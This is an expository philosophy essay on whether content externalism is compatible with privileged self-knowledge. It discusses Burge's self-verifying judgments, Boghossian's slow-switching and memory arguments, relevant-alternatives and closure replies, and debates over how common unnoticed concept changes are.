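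Ordinary coins look like a counterexample, because a coin's value depends on an economy and yet we can read it off the coin. Boghossian answers that we can do this only because the mint stamps the value on the coin, and that even then we are inferring the value from the stamp. So he imagines a currency in which every coin has the same metal, shape and design, and is worth five or ten cents depending on which mint made it. People couldn't tell what one of these coins was worth by inspecting it, however closely they looked. If thoughts about water and twater are like these coins, Oscar can't tell which he is having by looking inward.

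Burge can accept all of this, because he denies that people know their thoughts by looking inward. A cup is separate from any judgment about it. It can be there without anyone judging that it is, and a person can judge that it is there when it isn't, so she can mistake something else for it. Other people can also see the cup as well as she can. But a self-verifying judgment contains the thought it is about, so Oscar can't pick out the wrong one. His neighbours can often work out what he is thinking, but they can't make his thought part of their own judgments as he can.

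Donald Davidson, another externalist, criticised the idea of inner observation in 1987. He thought it was "fundamentally flawed" to compare Oscar examining his thoughts with a person examining their skin for sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so examining the skin won't show whether it is sunburned. Davidson objected that the comparison treats the mind as having an inner eye with a limited view, like that of a doctor who can see only the patient's skin.

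Burge rejects inner observation, so he has to say what else people's knowledge of their thoughts is based on. According to Boghossian, it can only be based on inference, observation or no evidence at all. An example of a judgment that needs no evidence is "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone thinks it. Burge's self-verifying judgments seem to be of this kind, but Boghossian doubts that self-knowledge in general could be. People can pay more or less attention to what they are thinking, and adults are usually better than children at reporting it. People also make mistakes about their own minds and overlook things in them. He thinks this would be hard to explain if self-knowledge needed no evidence.

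### "I have long wanted water"

Few judgments verify themselves, which helps explain Oscar's mistakes about his own mind. Suppose he believes he has dreamed since boyhood of living beside a lake, and he now judges "I have long wanted water". Making this judgment causes him to think about water (or twater, after a switch), but it doesn't cause him to want any, and it can't cause him to have wanted it years ago. He may be deceiving himself. Perhaps he first had the idea last month, when a colleague bought a house on a lake.

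He could instead judge only "I am thinking, with this very thought, that I have long wanted water". This judgment is self-verifying, but it would be true even if he had never wanted water.

The judgment about wanting water isn't self-verifying, for two reasons. First, it concerns an attitude, and Boghossian points out that people can judge that they want or fear something when they don't. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise, but nobody becomes frightened by judging "I am frightened". The same is true of belief, since Oscar can judge that he believes his job is worthwhile when he doesn't believe it. Second, the judgment concerns the past. Even "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" isn't self-verifying, because the thought it reports is over and can't be part of the judgment.

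After a slow switch, Oscar may also be wrong about what he wanted. If a concept of twater has replaced his old concept, he now judges that as a boy on Earth he wanted a liquid he had never come across. If he has both concepts, his old wish may still be about water while he reports it with his concept of twater. This can't happen with a self-verifying judgment, where he uses a single concept once. Here he reports the wish years after forming it, and the concept he uses may not be the same one.

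Boghossian thinks the most serious omission in Burge's account is knowledge of thoughts that have only just passed, like the one about bad composers and great arias. He regards this as a central case of self-knowledge. The fact that the thinker could have made the thought part of a self-verifying judgment doesn't explain how she knows what she thought when she made no such judgment.

Burge has said different things about how common self-verifying judgments are. Kraay quotes him as saying in 1996 that they make up "a significant segment of our everyday mental activity", and in 1998 that they are "just a small sub-class" of the self-knowledge on which people have special authority. Both claims may be true, if people make such judgments often but also know a great deal about themselves in other ways. Kraay sees no way of counting the judgments, because we can't observe other people's, and anyone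 who watches for her own will probably produce more of them. He adds that a person could in principle go through life without ever making one.

Kraay also considers an attempt to extend the account to attitudes. When someone judges "I doubt that arugula is tasty", her judgment contains the thought about arugula. Although it also mentions her doubt, it contains only a description of her as doubting, and a person can describe herself as doubting something that she doesn't doubt. Kraay calls the attempt a fallacy of composition. The fallacy is to assume that because the judgment can't be wrong about the content of her state, it can't be wrong about the whole state, including the attitude.

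Sven Bernecker accepted this limit in 1998. He suggested that privileged access to one's attitudes is a Cartesian superstition and that externalists should give it up. Kraay compares giving it up to becoming a sceptic because one argument against scepticism has failed. The comparison seems fair, because people normally know that they want lunch without looking for evidence. If Burge's account can't explain this, we need a further explanation.

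However, the account's narrow scope helps Burge answer the objection that people make mistakes about their own minds. As Kraay points out, Burge can say that only self-verifying judgments are infallible and accept that people can misjudge their wants and beliefs. If these few judgments amount to knowledge, they refute the claim that externalism rules out all armchair self-knowledge.

### Understanding and warrant

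Whether they amount to knowledge is disputed. Quassim Cassam and others have suggested that the traveller doesn't understand her own thought well enough to know it. One can see why from the case of a guest who repeats after her Finnish host a sentence that means "I am now saying that the lake is frozen". She makes the sentence true by saying it, but she has no idea what she has said.

Oscar is much better off than the guest. He uses "water" competently, knows what ice and steam are, and can follow a conversation about the reservoir. If understanding the thought required knowing the chemistry, nobody in 1750 would have known that they were thinking about water. Burge uses his arthritis patient to argue that people can have thoughts they only partly understand. He also argues that knowing a thought doesn't require knowing a lot about it. A critic could say that understanding requires being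 able to tell water thoughts from twater thoughts, but Burge rejects this demand.

Another objection is that a belief can be certain to be true without the believer knowing it. Suppose a pupil guesses that 7,919 is a prime number. Her belief is true and couldn't have been false, but she doesn't know it, because she has no warrant for it. Anthony Brueckner argued in the early 1990s that Burge had shown that self-verifying judgments are infallible, but not that they are knowledge. Boghossian argued that they aren't knowledge, because Oscar won't know tomorrow what he is said to know today.

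Oscar's judgment is more reliable than the pupil's guess, however. If she had used the same method to guess whether 7,921 was prime, and had guessed that it was, she would have been wrong, since it is 89 times 89. Oscar can put any thought after "I am thinking that" and he will always be right. Some philosophers, including John Gibbons and Jessica Brown, hold that this perfect reliability is enough for warrant.

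Others deny that reliability is enough. Boghossian adapts an example of Laurence BonJour's about a man called Sam, who believes that he is clairvoyant. Sam has no reason to believe this, and some scientific results count against it, but he is in fact reliably clairvoyant. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York, although news reports and apparently live television put the President in Washington. The reports are part of an official hoax, and Sam's belief is true. He also formed it reliably, but many people would say that he isn't justified in holding it, because it is irrational from his own point of view. Oscar is in a better position than Sam, since he has no evidence against his judgment before anyone tells him about the move. The example still suggests that a defender of Burge should look for a source of warrant besides reliability.

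In Burge and Peacocke's *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996), Burge argues that people have an entitlement to judgments about their own thoughts. An entitlement, in his sense, is a right to rely on a judgment, and a person can have this right without being able to say what gives it to her. Burge bases this entitlement partly on the infallibility of self-verifying judgments but mainly on people's capacity for critical reasoning, in which they assess their own reasons.

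Suppose Oscar thinks that the water on the road has frozen and concludes that he should drive slowly. He can do this without reflection, but he may also ask whether his thought about the road is a good reason to drive slowly. To ask this, he has to judge what he was thinking. If he had no right to rely on that judgment, he would be assessing a thought he had only guessed was his, which would give him no good reason to keep or change his conclusion. Since people do reason critically in this way, Burge concludes that they are entitled to rely on such judgments.

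If this argument succeeds, it should apply to more than self-verifying judgments. Critical reasoners assess their beliefs and intentions as well as their passing thoughts, so they would need an entitlement to judgments about all of these. This would help with "I have long wanted water", though people can be entitled to a false judgment.

Burge holds that Oscar keeps his entitlement through a slow switch. *Externalism and Authoritative Self-Knowledge* (1998) gives a possible reason, describing the entitlement as neutral about whether a person's thoughts depend on anything outside her body. If Oscar's right to rely on his judgments never depended on which liquid was in his taps, a change of liquid shouldn't take it away. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it isn't obvious that the entitlement persists, and Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*,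 sees a tension between externalism and self-knowledge within Burge's framework. The encyclopedia's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* raises a related worry that self-verifying judgments are too "hollow" to keep a reasoner from simple logical errors, which a critical reasoner should be able to avoid.

Burge holds that judgments about one's own thoughts are immune to brute error, meaning a mistake that doesn't come from carelessness or any malfunction, such as taking a very good wax apple for a real one. Larkin, in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, objects that this claim, together with Burge's account of entitlement, implies that some ordinary beliefs about the external world can have the same kind of warrant as beliefs about one's own thoughts. Self-knowledge would then be less special than Burge supposes.

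Christopher Peacocke asked whether Burge has the explanation backwards. On Burge's account, people are entitled to their judgments about their own thoughts because critical reasoning depends on those judgments. But it seems more natural to say that people can use the judgments in critical reasoning because they are already entitled to them. An auditor needs reliable records to check a company's finances, but her need doesn't make the records reliable. Peacocke's question resembles one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

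This seems to me a good objection to Burge's explanation, but it doesn't refute his whole argument. If we are sure that a competent auditor has done her job, we can infer that her records were reliable, even though doing her job didn't make them reliable. Similarly, the fact that people reason critically may show that they are entitled to judgments about their thoughts, even if it doesn't explain where the entitlement comes from.

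Peacocke's explanation is that people who report a thought reuse the concepts they used in thinking it. This might cover some judgments that don't contain the thought they report. If Oscar wants a glass of water now and says so, he may well be using the same concept in the want and in the report, although the report doesn't create the want. But that explains only why he gets the content right, not how he knows that he wants the water rather than, say, is imagining it. Aaron Zimmerman suggests instead that the judgment is warranted because the thinker has direct access to the state it is about.

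Sanford Goldberg and Parent propose that a self-verifying judgment counts as knowledge if the thinker is aware, as she makes it, that it verifies itself. This would give her a reason of her own to trust it, which Sam lacked. However, most people have never considered whether their judgments verify themselves. If this awareness were the only source of warrant, they wouldn't know what they were thinking until someone explained self-verification to them.

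## Whether knowing a thought requires telling it apart from its twin

Suppose Oscar's judgments about his present thoughts are always true and he has some warrant for them. An incompatibilist can still point out that he is unable to tell his thought apart from the one he would have had on the other planet. The argument from this is short:

1. Oscar cannot tell from the armchair whether the thought he expresses with "water is wet" is about water or about twater.
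2. So he does not know from the armchair what he is thinking.

Almost no one disputes the first step, and Burge grants it. *On Being Internally the Same* even proposes to define internalism and externalism as views about how much a person's mental states can vary without her being able to tell by introspection. On that definition, someone who thought Oscar could always tell the difference would hardly be an externalist.

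Boghossian's dime example showed that the second step doesn't follow from the first. The argument needs a further premise that connects knowing a thing with telling it apart from other things.

### The missing premise

The simplest candidate premise is that a person knows something only if she can rule out every way it could be false. Oscar can't rule out that he is thinking about twater, so on this premise he doesn't know that he is thinking about water.

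If knowing something required ruling out every alternative, people would know almost nothing. In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Jackman observes that he couldn't tell his parents from their Twin Earth counterparts if someone swapped them, yet he knows his parents when he sees them. Anyone who accepts the requirement has to deny that he does, and then externalism leaves knowledge of one's own thoughts no worse off than knowledge that one's mother is in the room. Sawyer (1999), in *An externalist account of introspective knowledge*, argues that sceptics about content tacitly assume that introspective knowledge differs significantly from other kinds. Without that assumption, it is hard to see why Oscar should have to rule out more to know his own thoughts than Jackman does to know his parents.

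A weaker premise is that knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. Alvin Goldman defended this idea in 1976, writing that someone who knows a thing "distinguishes or discriminates the truth of p from relevant alternatives", where *p* is what he knows. In Goldman's best-known example, a driver in ordinary countryside sees a barn and knows that it is one, although he couldn't tell it from a painted façade at that distance. He doesn't need to, because there are no façades around. But if he drives into a county where people have put up façades along the road, and happens to look at the one real barn, most philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn.

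Boghossian uses this premise in *Content and Self-Knowledge*. His traveller has moved back and forth between the planets several times without knowing it, and each time has stayed long enough for his concepts to change. As Gallegos points out in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible* (2015), Burge had treated such moves as a mere logical possibility, whereas Boghossian supposes that Twin Earth exists and that the traveller has lived there. Put in terms of water, his argument runs as follows:

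1. The traveller is now on Twin Earth, thinking that twater is wet.
2. Because of his moves, the possibility that he is thinking that water is wet is a relevant alternative.
3. To know what he is thinking, he must be able to rule this alternative out.
4. He can rule it out only by investigating his surroundings.
5. So he cannot know from the armchair what he is thinking.

It makes no difference that the traveller has never heard of Twin Earth. Boghossian writes that "epistemic relevance is not a subjective concept", and the driver in Goldman's example hasn't heard of the façades either.

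The second step depends on what makes an alternative relevant. *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems* (Bradley 2014) mentions views on which this depends on the person's physical circumstances, on how much she has at stake, or on the situation of whoever is saying that she knows. Boghossian's remark fits the first view, on which the moves make the other thought relevant whatever anybody believes about them. The third view is called contextualism. A contextualist could say that Oscar's neighbour is right to say over breakfast that Oscar knows what he is thinking, while someone who has just told a seminar about Twin Earth would be wrong to say so.

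The third step is ambiguous because "rule out" can mean different things. The driver fails to rule out a façade because he would have taken it for a barn. In 1981, Robert Nozick turned this idea into a general condition on knowledge, that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. The driver's belief doesn't meet this condition, since he would still have held it if he had been looking at a façade. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens replied in 1994 that if incompatibilists are relying on Nozick's condition, their argument fails, because self-verifying judgments meet it.

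The table compares the driver with Oscar, who is on Earth and judges that he is thinking that water is wet.

| | The driver, facing a real barn | Oscar, thinking that water is wet |
|---|---|---|
| The alternative | He is facing a façade | He is on Twin Earth, thinking that twater is wet |
| How things would seem | The same | The same |
| What he would believe | That he is facing a barn | That he is thinking that twater is wet |
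| Would the belief be true? | No | Yes |

On Twin Earth, Oscar's judgment and the thought it contains would both be about twater. The difference from Earth is easy to miss because he would use the same sentence in both places.

Oscar's judgment meets Nozick's condition however near or far away Twin Earth is. The condition requires only that he not make the judgment in situations where it would be false, and nobody can make a self-verifying judgment falsely. Meeting the condition doesn't prove that he knows what he is thinking. The pupil who guesses that 7,919 is prime also meets it, because her belief couldn't have been false. But the incompatibilist was looking for a reason to say that Oscar doesn't know, and this condition doesn't provide one.

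Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, extends the reply to beliefs that don't contain the thought they are about. On his account, a conscious thought causes a belief that one is having it and passes its content on to that belief. He compares this with walking around the kitchen looking for water. A desire for water caused the walking, and that is enough to make it a search for water rather than for something else. A thought about twater would likewise have caused a belief that one was thinking about twater. Gibbons admits that not just any kind of causation will do and that he can't say exactly which kind is needed.

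An incompatibilist may object that what matters is the basis for Oscar's belief, which would be the same in both places. Oscar's introspection doesn't favour water over twater, just as the driver's visual experience doesn't favour a barn over a façade. Mulnix argues along these lines in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*. She says that if the justification for a belief has to come from inside the thinker, the inner state that justifies Oscar's belief must "disqualify" false beliefs. She thinks this makes externalism very hard to combine with self-knowledge, since the inner state would be the same if he were thinking about twater.

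But the driver's visual experience can lead him to a false belief, whereas Oscar's inner state leads to a true self-verifying judgment on either planet, about water on Earth and about twater on Twin Earth. To deny that Oscar knows his thought, the incompatibilist would have to require that a thinker's grounds differ whenever the contents of her judgments do. That requirement is close to the claim that nobody knows a thought unless she can tell it apart from its twin, which the missing premise was supposed to establish.

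In 1999, Sanford Goldberg suggested a narrower premise, that a person doesn't know the content of what she says or believes if she recognises that her words have more than one relevant interpretation and has nothing to help her decide between them. This seems reasonable, but it applies only to someone who is aware of the alternatives, such as a traveller who has learned of his moves, and not to Boghossian's traveller, who suspects nothing. Brueckner disputes the premise even for a traveller who has been told of his moves.

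### Brueckner's closure argument

We can also connect Oscar's two thoughts without a traveller. Knowledge is closed under known entailment if a person who knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, also knows or can come to know the other. For example, if you know that the parcel weighs three kilos, and that three kilos is less than five, you can work out that it weighs less than five.

Brueckner used this principle in 1990 to set out a sceptical argument, which Jackman quotes in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*. In steps, and with Oscar in place of Brueckner, it is this:

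1. If Oscar knows that he is thinking that some water is dripping, then he knows that he is not thinking, instead, that some twater is dripping.
2. He doesn't know that he is not thinking that some twater is dripping, because if he were on Twin Earth thinking so, everything would seem to him exactly as it does now.
3. So he doesn't know that he is thinking that some water is dripping.

If this argument works, it applies to everyone as long as externalism is true, even if no one has moved Oscar and Twin Earth doesn't exist.

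However, closure alone can't be the missing premise, because it supports only the first step, that Oscar has either both pieces of knowledge or neither. The second step assumes that Oscar can't know which of two situations he is in if they would seem the same to him, and that assumption is what needed to be justified.

The argument also has the same form as a familiar one about the external world. In Bradley's version, Bob knows that he has hands. If he has hands, he isn't a brain in a vat that someone is feeding experiences. But he doesn't seem to know that he isn't a brain in a vat, because everything would seem the same to him if he were. Philosophers have several answers to this argument, and Oscar can use them too.

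One answer is to give up closure, as Nozick and Fred Dretske did. Nozick's condition can hold for a belief and fail for something it entails. If Bob had no hands, he would probably have noticed, but if he were a brain in a vat, he would still believe that he wasn't one. Similarly, Oscar's belief that he is thinking that water is dripping meets the condition, but his belief that he isn't thinking about XYZ may not. Suppose he has read about a liquid made of XYZ on a distant planet. If XYZ had been coming out of his taps for years, he would be thinking about XYZ but would still say that he wasn't.

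Bradley thinks the inference fails because the relevant alternatives change between the premise and the conclusion. To know that he has hands, Bob has to rule out having hooks, but this doesn't help him rule out being a brain in a vat, which he must do to know that he isn't one. On this view, Oscar could know he is thinking that water is dripping because he can rule out that he is thinking about milk. Asking whether he is thinking about twater adds an alternative he didn't have to consider before. Bradley holds that the same approach removes the apparent conflict between externalism and armchair self-knowledge.

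A philosopher who wants to keep closure can reverse the argument. G. E. Moore held that he knew he had hands and could therefore conclude that the sceptic was wrong. Oscar could likewise reason that he is thinking that water is dripping, that this is a different thought from one about twater, and that he is therefore not thinking about twater. Someone who accepts Moore's reasoning has little reason to object to Oscar's. Oscar's feels too easy because he hasn't compared the two thoughts or found out anything about his taps, but it is no easier than Moore's.

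So far, no premise has made the argument work without ruling out a great deal of ordinary knowledge or assuming the point at issue. Morvarid (2012) reaches a similar view about Boghossian's version in *The Epistemological Bases of the Slow Switching Argument*. He observes that it isn't clear which principle the argument rests on, finds two that philosophers have suggested implausible, and concludes that the argument "never gets off the ground". That may be too strong, because the failure of two principles doesn't show there is no third. But it is fair to ask the incompatibilist to state the principle.

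### Knowing a content and comparing contents

Even if Oscar can know what he is thinking, he still lacks what Falvey and Owens call comparative knowledge of content, which is knowledge of whether two of his thoughts have the same content. They distinguish this from knowledge of content, which he has if he knows that the thought he is having is the thought that water is wet. They argue that if externalism is true, introspection can still give him knowledge of content but not comparative knowledge.

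So Oscar can correctly report what he thinks when he says "water is wet" both before and after a slow switch, but he would wrongly say that he had thought the same thing both times.

A photocopier roughly illustrates how someone could report a thought correctly without being able to tell it apart from its twin. It copies whatever page is on the glass, so the copy always matches the page, but it doesn't check whether today's page is the same as yesterday's. The comparison also shows why critics are uneasy, since a photocopier doesn't know what is on the page. A defender of Falvey and Owens can answer that Oscar, unlike the machine, understands the thought he reports and can reason with it, though critics such as Cassam doubt that he understands it well enough.

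Arguably, people never had this comparative ability. Owens (1992), in *Psychophysical supervenience*, attacks the view, which he calls Cartesian, that a rational person can tell whether two of her attitudes are the same or different without knowing anything about the external world. He thinks this view is an unstated premise of many arguments for internalism. For example, a cook might learn from an American friend that zucchini cook quickly and from a British one that courgettes cook quickly, and think that these are two vegetables and that she has two beliefs. If the content of a belief depends only on what it is about and what it says of it, she has the same belief twice and cannot discover this by reflection alone. Followers of Gottlob Frege would deny this, because they hold that she thinks of the vegetable in two different ways and so has two contents. The example will therefore persuade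 only people who are already inclined to reject the Cartesian view.

The distinction also has consequences for closure. If Oscar knows that he is thinking about water, and knows that thoughts about water aren't thoughts about twater, closure lets him conclude that he isn't thinking about twater. That looks like the comparative knowledge he was supposed to lack. Someone who accepts the distinction can reject closure, as Nozick did, or say that Oscar knows this about his present thought but still can't compare it with thoughts he had at other times. The second option seems easier to accept, but it makes this knowledge rather odd, because Oscar would have expressed his conclusion in the same words, with equal confidence, on the other planet.

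Knowledge of content without the comparative kind may not amount to knowing *what* one is thinking. Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, argues that Burge's defenders have shown only that Oscar can know *that* he is thinking that water is wet. The argument about switches concerned whether he knows *what* he is thinking, which Parent regards as a distinct kind of knowledge that needs a further defence.

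Parent's own defence is that whether someone knows what or who something is depends on the purpose. If a courier asks whether you know who lives next door, a surname is enough, but it may not be if the police ask. If Oscar wants to answer a sceptic who doubts that he can be certain of anything, he can point to his judgment that he is thinking that water is wet, which is certain to be true. Parent says that Oscar may know what he is thinking for that purpose, but that he doesn't if his purpose is to tell thoughts about water from thoughts about twater. On this view, the two sides may be using different standards for the same ability, which would help explain why they have struggled to convince each other.

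### Warfield and Ludlow on how common switches are

Many philosophers instead question the second step of Boghossian's argument, that the other thought is a relevant alternative. In 1992 Ted Warfield pointed out that it is relevant only for people in unusual circumstances. If nobody has ever moved you to Twin Earth, you don't need to rule out a thought about twater, just as a driver in ordinary countryside doesn't need to rule out a façade. Boghossian's argument would then show only that externalism doesn't guarantee armchair self-knowledge. Gibbons likewise takes it to show at most that our knowledge of our thoughts depends more on empirical circumstances than we may have believed.

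Peter Ludlow replied in 1995 that the circumstances aren't unusual, since people on Earth also move between communities that attach different meanings to the same word. An American who settles in England and keeps talking about "chicory", unaware that the word names a different plant there, might come to mean what her neighbours mean. Ludlow also mentions "pragmatism", which different circles of philosophers use for different but superficially similar doctrines. A student who changes departments could come to hold beliefs about another doctrine without noticing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such undetected changes may be as common as the potential for a word to have several related meanings.

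Some incompatibilists argue that if concepts often change unnoticed, then to know what they are thinking, people must be able to rule out a change even in concepts that have stayed the same. Similarly, if many counterfeit coins are in circulation, a shopkeeper may not know that the coin in her hand is genuine, even if it is and no counterfeit has ever entered her shop.

The counterfeit comparison supports a narrower conclusion than they need, though. Counterfeit coins make it harder to know that a coin is genuine, but not that a banknote is. Confusion about salad greens may threaten someone's knowledge of her thoughts about chicory and endive, and perhaps about other vegetables whose names vary between countries. It is much less clear that it threatens her knowledge of her thoughts about her brother or her left foot.

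*Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) gives an example with a number word, "billion". The word has always meant a thousand million in the United States, but it used to mean a million million in Australia and some other places. Suzy grew up partly in each country, belongs equally to both communities and doesn't know exactly how many a billion is. During a summer in Australia, she reads that the US national debt is $13 billion. That winter, in the United States, she reads that Bill Gates is worth $53 billion. Both statements are true as their writers meant them. She concludes that Gates could easily pay off the debt, although his fortune would cover only about 0.4 per cent of it.

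Suzy's mistake is about comparative content, because she takes two thoughts to involve the same number when they don't. She made it without being unknowingly moved to a new environment, and she could have avoided it by checking a dictionary. Her case also suggests that what matters is how often this kind of variation goes unnoticed, not how many words vary. Anyone who worked out the sum in full would find that one of her figures was a thousand times larger than she had assumed.

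Warfield's second reply, in 1997, was that externalism and armchair self-knowledge are compatible however common unnoticed switches are. Two claims are incompatible only if they can't both be true. Even if switches happened every day in our world, there could be another in which everyone spoke one uniform dialect and nobody moved. People there could have armchair self-knowledge even though externalism was true, and one such world is enough to show that the two are compatible. Ludlow answered the same year that philosophers became interested in the subject because actual people seem to know their own thoughts. If externalism means that they don't, it would hardly help that people in an imaginary world do.

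Warfield and Ludlow can both be right, since Warfield is discussing what is possible and Ludlow what is actually the case. Smoking heavily all your life is compatible with living to a hundred and ten, but that is no reason to expect smokers to live that long. However, Ludlow's point matters only if switches are common, and his examples don't obviously show that they are.

### Whether these are slow switches

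An American who spends two weeks in London has made a quick switch at most. On the usual view, her word "chicory" still refers to whatever it referred to at home, so she may be saying something false when she calls the food on her plate "chicory". To show a change of content, Ludlow needs examples of people who stay much longer, or an argument that social surroundings can change what a word refers to faster than physical surroundings do.

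In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Jackman argues that the American's willingness to accept correction from the English people around her isn't enough to change her concept. If an Englishman told her that she was using "chicory" for the wrong plant, she might well take his word for it, but only because she doesn't know that the English use the word differently. If she knew, she would probably say that she was speaking American English and had been right all along. Jackman allows that her concept might change if she took part in a good deal of conversation about chicory in England and none in North America.

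That seems right, and it makes a complete change rather unlikely in this example. Someone who often buys and cooks chicory in England will soon notice that the shops use the name for a different plant. To change without noticing, she would have to talk about chicory for years without ever finding out which plant people meant. "Pragmatism" is a better example in that doctrines are harder to tell apart than plants. But it is often unclear whether two groups of philosophers use the word for different doctrines or disagree about a single one, and in the second case a student who moves between them hasn't switched.

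Keith Butler tried to show in 1997 that physical surroundings change often enough too. Suppose that a brand of cola has slightly different recipes in Europe and the United States, and only experts can taste the difference. Butler thinks an average drinker who has spent time in both places would have two cola concepts without knowing it, and that the same would go for beers, pizzas and flowers. Jackman replies that a brand of cola isn't a natural kind like water. A rival company's exact copy wouldn't be that brand, and the European version is that brand even if its recipe is different. A switch would require two unrelated companies to have chosen the same name, which seldom happens.

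Similar caution applies to water itself. Tap water contains different minerals and additives in different towns, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If each mixture counted as a different kind, anyone who moved to another town would be at risk of a slow switch. Most people would say it is all water with different things dissolved in it. Jackman doubts that words for natural kinds switch even in Oscar's case, and thinks it more likely that they become general enough to apply in both places. If he is right, a slow switch doesn't replace a thought about water with one about twater, and Boghossian's second step needs restating.

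Jackman also argues that, contrary to what incompatibilists think, unnoticed changes are common under internalism (the view that content depends only on the individual) rather than externalism. He considers Burge's arthritis patient, whom he calls Bert, after the doctor has told Bert that arthritis can't occur in the thigh. An externalist can say that Bert was thinking about arthritis all along and has corrected a false belief about it. An internalist will typically say that Bert used to have a different concept, which covered ailments in the thigh, and that he replaced it when he accepted the correction. But Bert says that he used to be wrong about arthritis, so on the internalist account he is mistaken about what he used to think, even though he hasn't forgotten anything.

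People accept this kind of correction far more often than they change countries. If a concept also depended on all the beliefs it figured in, as some internalists hold, it would change whenever the thinker learned something new about its subject. So Jackman concludes that if unnoticed changes of content undermine self-knowledge, they are a bigger problem for internalists. He adds that externalists can at least explain the thinker's mistake by her ignorance of some fact about her surroundings. Bert isn't ignorant of any such fact once the doctor has spoken.

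An internalist can reply that Bert was present when his concept changed. He can remember that he used to apply "arthritis" to his thigh and that he stopped when the doctor corrected him, so he can work out by reflection alone that his use has changed. If he calls this a change of belief rather than of concept, he may lack the right theory of concepts. Oscar could have the right theory and still be unable to tell, because he lacks information about his taps. Jackman has a good argument that internalists can't treat every unnoticed change as a disaster for self-knowledge, but the changes they have to accept are less troubling than Oscar's.

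### What each side has established

A compatibilist who relies entirely on Warfield's first reply has to say that whether Oscar knows his own thoughts depends partly on whether somebody has moved him. Oscar would then have known what he was thinking before the moves and stopped knowing afterwards, although nothing changed that he could notice. Goldberg objected in 2006 that this gives up too much. Descartes thought that he could know what he was thinking even if a demon was deceiving him about everything else, and many people who reject the rest of his philosophy still find this convincing. On the relevant-alternatives defence, a sufficiently active demon could take that knowledge away too.

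The defence based on Nozick's condition doesn't have this consequence. A self-verifying judgment meets the condition wherever the thinker is and however often she has switched environments. If that defence succeeds, the frequency of switches doesn't affect whether Oscar knows the content of his present thought, and Ludlow's examples are irrelevant. But it protects only a narrow range of judgments, plus any that Gibbons's account can add, and it assumes that a thinker doesn't need grounds that would differ if her thought did. Boghossian evidently wasn't persuaded. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Content and Justification*, he still held, when he republished his essays, that we don't satisfactorily understand how people could know their own minds if externalism is true.

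Compatibilists have shown that Oscar's inability to tell two thoughts apart doesn't by itself imply that he is ignorant of either. That conclusion needs a further principle, and nobody has yet produced one that both sides accept. Incompatibilists have shown that an externalist must give up armchair knowledge of whether two thoughts have the same content, at least for people whose surroundings have changed in the relevant way. Most compatibilists grant this and regard it as a modest loss. For Suzy the loss was significant, even though she could have correctly reported each of her thoughts about billions as she had it.

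## What the traveller remembers

A self-verifying judgment covers only the thought it contains. Once that thought has passed, Oscar has to rely on memory to say what it was. Boghossian turned this into an objection to Burge known as the memory argument. If Oscar won't know tomorrow what he is thinking today, Boghossian says, then he doesn't know it today either.

### Told about the switches, but not when

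The argument uses a situation that Burge himself described, in a passage Kraay quotes. After decades of slow switches in both directions, someone tells the traveller about the moves and asks him when they took place. Burge thought the traveller couldn't work this out by comparing his memories.

Suppose this happens to Oscar. On Monday he thinks that water is wet, and judges that he is thinking it. On Tuesday a stranger convinces him that he has changed planets several times, but won't say when. Oscar wonders whether yesterday's thought was about water or twater. He can't tell without finding out where he was on Monday and how long he had been there. Burge conceded that someone in this position might not know the answer, and said that such questions about memory need "a more complex story". But he insisted that Monday's judgment was true and fully justified when Oscar made it.

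In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian appeals to a principle he calls a platitude. If a person knows something, and later remembers everything he knew at that time, then he still knows it. So if Oscar doesn't know on Tuesday what he thought earlier, either he has forgotten it or he never knew it. Boghossian thinks we can exclude forgetting by stipulation, since nothing in the story requires Oscar to have a bad memory. He adds that it would be odd if thoughts whose contents depend on the environment were easy to know but difficult to remember. He concludes that Oscar never knew what he was thinking, and that Burge's self-verifying judgments aren't knowledge, though he leaves open what they are instead.

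Ludlow put the argument into numbered form in 1995. With Oscar as the traveller, it runs as follows:

1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then whatever he knows at the earlier time he also knows at the later time.
2. Oscar forgot nothing.
3. At the later time, Oscar doesn't know what he was thinking at the earlier time.
4. So he didn't know it at the earlier time.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to defend Burge has to reject at least one of them. Philosophers have tried rejecting each.

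There are two different reasons to think that Oscar doesn't know later what he was thinking. In the story about Monday and Tuesday, he doesn't know which planet he was on, and this ignorance can become apparent overnight, with no change in his concepts. But on the replacement account, which Boghossian assumes, Oscar has lost his concept of water after twenty years on Twin Earth, so he can't even think, let alone know, that he used to think that water is wet.

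Burge can answer the overnight version more easily. If a friend asks Oscar on Tuesday what he was thinking yesterday, he will say "that water is wet", and he will be right, because he is still using the same concept. He can't say which of the two liquids he was thinking about, but he couldn't have said on Monday either, so he has lost nothing. At most, this shows that he never had comparative knowledge of content, which Falvey and Owens had already given up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Falvey and Owens can hold that memory preserves Oscar's knowledge of what he thought without enabling him to tell that thought from its twin.

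The version in which his concept has changed is harder, and most of the published replies are about that one.

### Losing knowledge without forgetting

Brueckner objected in 1997 that forgetting isn't the only way to lose knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a driver knows that there is at least one barn nearby, then crosses into the county with the painted barn façades. He has forgotten nothing, and he still believes, truly, that there is a barn nearby, but he may no longer know it. On Brueckner's view, a slow switch can undermine Oscar's knowledge of his past thoughts in the same way.

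An incompatibilist might stipulate that Oscar meets every condition for knowing by memory what he used to think. Brueckner answers that this contradicts the rest of the story, because having gone through a slow switch keeps Oscar from meeting at least one of those conditions.

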